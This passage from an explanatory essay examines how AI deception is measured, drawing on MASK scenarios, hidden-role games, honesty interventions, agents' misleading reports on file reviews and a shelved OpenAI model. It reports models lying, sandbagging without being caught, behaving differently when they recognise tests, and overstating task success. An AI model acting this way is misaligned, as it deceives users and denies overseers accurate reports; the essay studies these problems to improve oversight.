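In one MASK scenario, the model plays a Secret Service agent who knows of a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a thriller-style scene in which the agent snapped to attention and showed "no hint of the adrenaline" in its veins. This reply is a lie under MASK's rules, but it reads more as if the model treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

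Smith and colleagues then asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such instructions in real use. The larger and newer models mostly said no, and most of the models found the MASK scenarios much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When asked who had probably written the instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues point out that the questions themselves may have made the models suspicious, so the answers do not prove that a model notices the artificiality when nobody asks.

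A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its honesty, but it may lie more freely if it thinks it is playing a part. Casey and colleagues expect that a model which recognised an evaluation would deceive less, making their figures too low. But they also say that consequences matter less in a game, which suggests that the model would deceive more and their figures would be too high. That seems at least as likely in a game with points and a death room.

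The problem also affects attempts to train deception away. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, as evidence that modern training had not eliminated scheming. Even if tests found no scheming, the result would be ambiguous, because a model that had only learned to recognise the tests would produce the same result.

Games have an advantage for measuring capability, because a model that knows it is playing Werewolf shows fairly accurately how skilled it is if it tries to win. But a model might not try, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without being caught.

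### Whether there are any confirmed examples

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more basic objection. They argue that researchers have too few examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception to test whether a detector catches it. Strategic deception, the most worrying kind, occurs when a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

Deceptive behavior can be a reflex or a plan, and it can be hard to tell which. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, and a dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden whether or not it needs to go out. Neither animal has to think about what anyone believes, whereas a poker player who bluffs considers what the opponent believes and would act differently if those beliefs were different. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like the opossum,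 so a detector that catches it might not catch a model that bluffs.

Role-play is another difficulty. A model told to be a dishonest trader may be much like an actor who delivers a false line without trying to deceive the audience.

Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to admit that it wasn't. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

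They consider several ways round these problems:

- **Counting any statement the model believes false** avoids the need to show a plan, but researchers still have to establish the belief and decide how to treat fiction.
- **Using the model's written reasoning** gives clear labels when the model writes down its intention. But a detector tested on such cases may only recognise deception that the model has put into words.
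- **Training a belief into a model** does not remove the need to check that the model really holds it.
- **Studying behaviour in ordinary use** makes the setting real but leaves more possible explanations for what the model did.
- **Hoping that detectors carry over from simple cases** may turn out to be justified, but nobody can confirm it without the missing examples.

One reply is that an overseer should not care whether deception is strategic, because a user who wrongly believes that a program works is equally badly off whether or not the agent planned the deception. Smith and colleagues accept that unplanned false reports do harm, but they argue that developers can measure and correct them in the ordinary way, because the model is not trying to defeat the measurement. This is a good reason to treat planned deception as a separate problem. It also means that their objection does not apply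 to detectors meant to catch false reports of any origin.

Games also supply some of what Smith and colleagues say is missing. They observe that if we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. A language model's beliefs and desires are usually both in doubt. In a hidden-role game, the researcher has told the model what to aim for, and the log records what it has seen. A werewolf's false claim is also very close to a poker player's bluff. Smith and colleagues list the Among Us study by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso among the most sophisticated examples of deception they know of in current models. We still can't tell from the game whether the model wants to win or is portraying a character who does, but that is a much narrower question.

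Researchers can go further by changing what the audience knows and seeing whether the model adapts. Smith and colleagues recommend such experiments, and the second version of Four Bridges comes close to being one. In that version, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped deceiving when the other agents learned that somebody had inside information. A fixed habit of keeping secrets would not have produced that change. But the new instructions might have triggered a different habit, such as being open when people ask for information, so one such experiment is not conclusive.

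There is also some evidence that methods for making models more honest work across settings. Casey and colleagues applied two such methods, both developed without their game, to Qwen3.6-27B. One pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the other trains the model to resist pressure to be dishonest. The untreated model deceived in 86% of runs. The strongest version of the first method reduced this to 0%, and the second to 6%. In earlier experiments, both methods also worked on MASK, on impostors in Among Us and on models with hidden behaviours.

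This makes it more plausible that deception in games has something in common with deception elsewhere. But a method that makes a model more forthcoming doesn't detect deception, and both methods used the same data. None of the tests includes a confirmed case of strategic deception, so they can't resolve the main objection.

### Misleading people at work

Early evidence from outside games came mostly from staged situations. Casey and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which an AI stock trader used inside information and hid this from its manager, and another in which a simulated company assistant lied to auditors without much pressure. Apollo Research's scheming tests, from the same year, were also staged. Smyth and colleagues note that such tests give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. These tests show that a model can deceive when it has a reason to, but they raise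 the same doubts about role-play as MASK.

The later studies of file reviews and coding sessions did not use staged scenarios. Smyth and colleagues gave agents ordinary work with no goal to protect, and most of the incomplete reviews still misled the reader. Among the unfaithful claims that Yang and colleagues could classify, 69% overstated the success of the task. A werewolf player lies about which side he is on, whereas an agent in these studies misdescribes what it has done and may have no hidden side at all.

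GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly had a similar failing. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived more than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users.

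Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says the model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task. That suggests a trade-off, since a more persistent agent may also be more likely to exceed its instructions.

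All three accounts rely on the same Wall Street Journal report, and none gives figures, so they don't show how much more deceptive the model was. Still, it matters that a developer gave greater deceptiveness as a reason for withholding a product. The tests apparently examined whether the model reported its work honestly, which hidden-role games do not measure.

Seven models appear in both Four Bridges and Smyth and colleagues' file reviews, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows how often each model deceived in the original version of the game, and how often it misled the reader when it had left a review incomplete. (The figure for GPT-5.6 Luna in the game is an estimate from the overall rate and the other models' results.)

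| Model | Deceived in the game | Misled the reader about an incomplete review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about 51% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 59% |

The most honest model in the game was among the more misleading ones when reviewing files, and Opus 5, which deceived in every game, misled readers of its reviews least often. The correlation between deceiving in the game and misleading readers is about −0.57. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that deceptive players make honest workers. But the game would not have helped anyone choose a trustworthy agent for file reviews, and might have led them to choose badly.

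### The study that would settle it

That comparison is about which models deceive. The equivalent question for detection is whether models that catch liars in games also make good overseers, which a study could test fairly directly.

Many models would read the same finished games, with the roles hidden, and estimate the probability that each speaker was deceiving the others. Scoring these estimates instead of wins would prevent skill at persuasion and teamwork from affecting the results. Zhang and colleagues rewarded social reading separately from winning for a similar reason.

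The same models would then oversee other agents by reading their reports on ordinary work. The experimenters would use logs to check what each agent had done, but the overseers would not see the logs at first. Most of the reports should be accurate, and the overseers should not know how many are misleading. Their score would be the share of misleading reports they caught while wrongly flagging, say, 1% of the accurate ones. In a second round, they could question the agents and read the logs, which would show whether skill in games still matters when overseers have better evidence. Human overseers should do both rounds too.

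A simple correlation between the two scores would not be enough, because a generally capable model will probably do well at both. The researchers would need to remove the effect of general ability. If r is the correlation between game and oversight scores, and a and b are their correlations with general ability, the correlation that remains is

(r − ab) / √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)].

For example, suppose game and oversight scores have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.75 with general ability. After controlling for general ability, the correlation between the two scores falls to 0.09. Game scores would then add almost nothing to an ordinary capability measure for predicting oversight scores.

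The study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting even a simple correlation of 0.5. Most experiments on hidden-role games have used fewer than 20, and models from the same company are not really independent.

A training experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train one copy of a model to detect deception in games, train another for the same amount of time on unrelated problems, and compare how well the two detect deception in the work reports. If only the first copy improved, it would have learned something from the games that is useful for oversight.

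No published study appears to have done either. He et al. came fairly close when they took a model trained on hidden-role games and tested it in conversations outside those games. But they measured how the model deceived people, not whether it had become better at noticing when others did.
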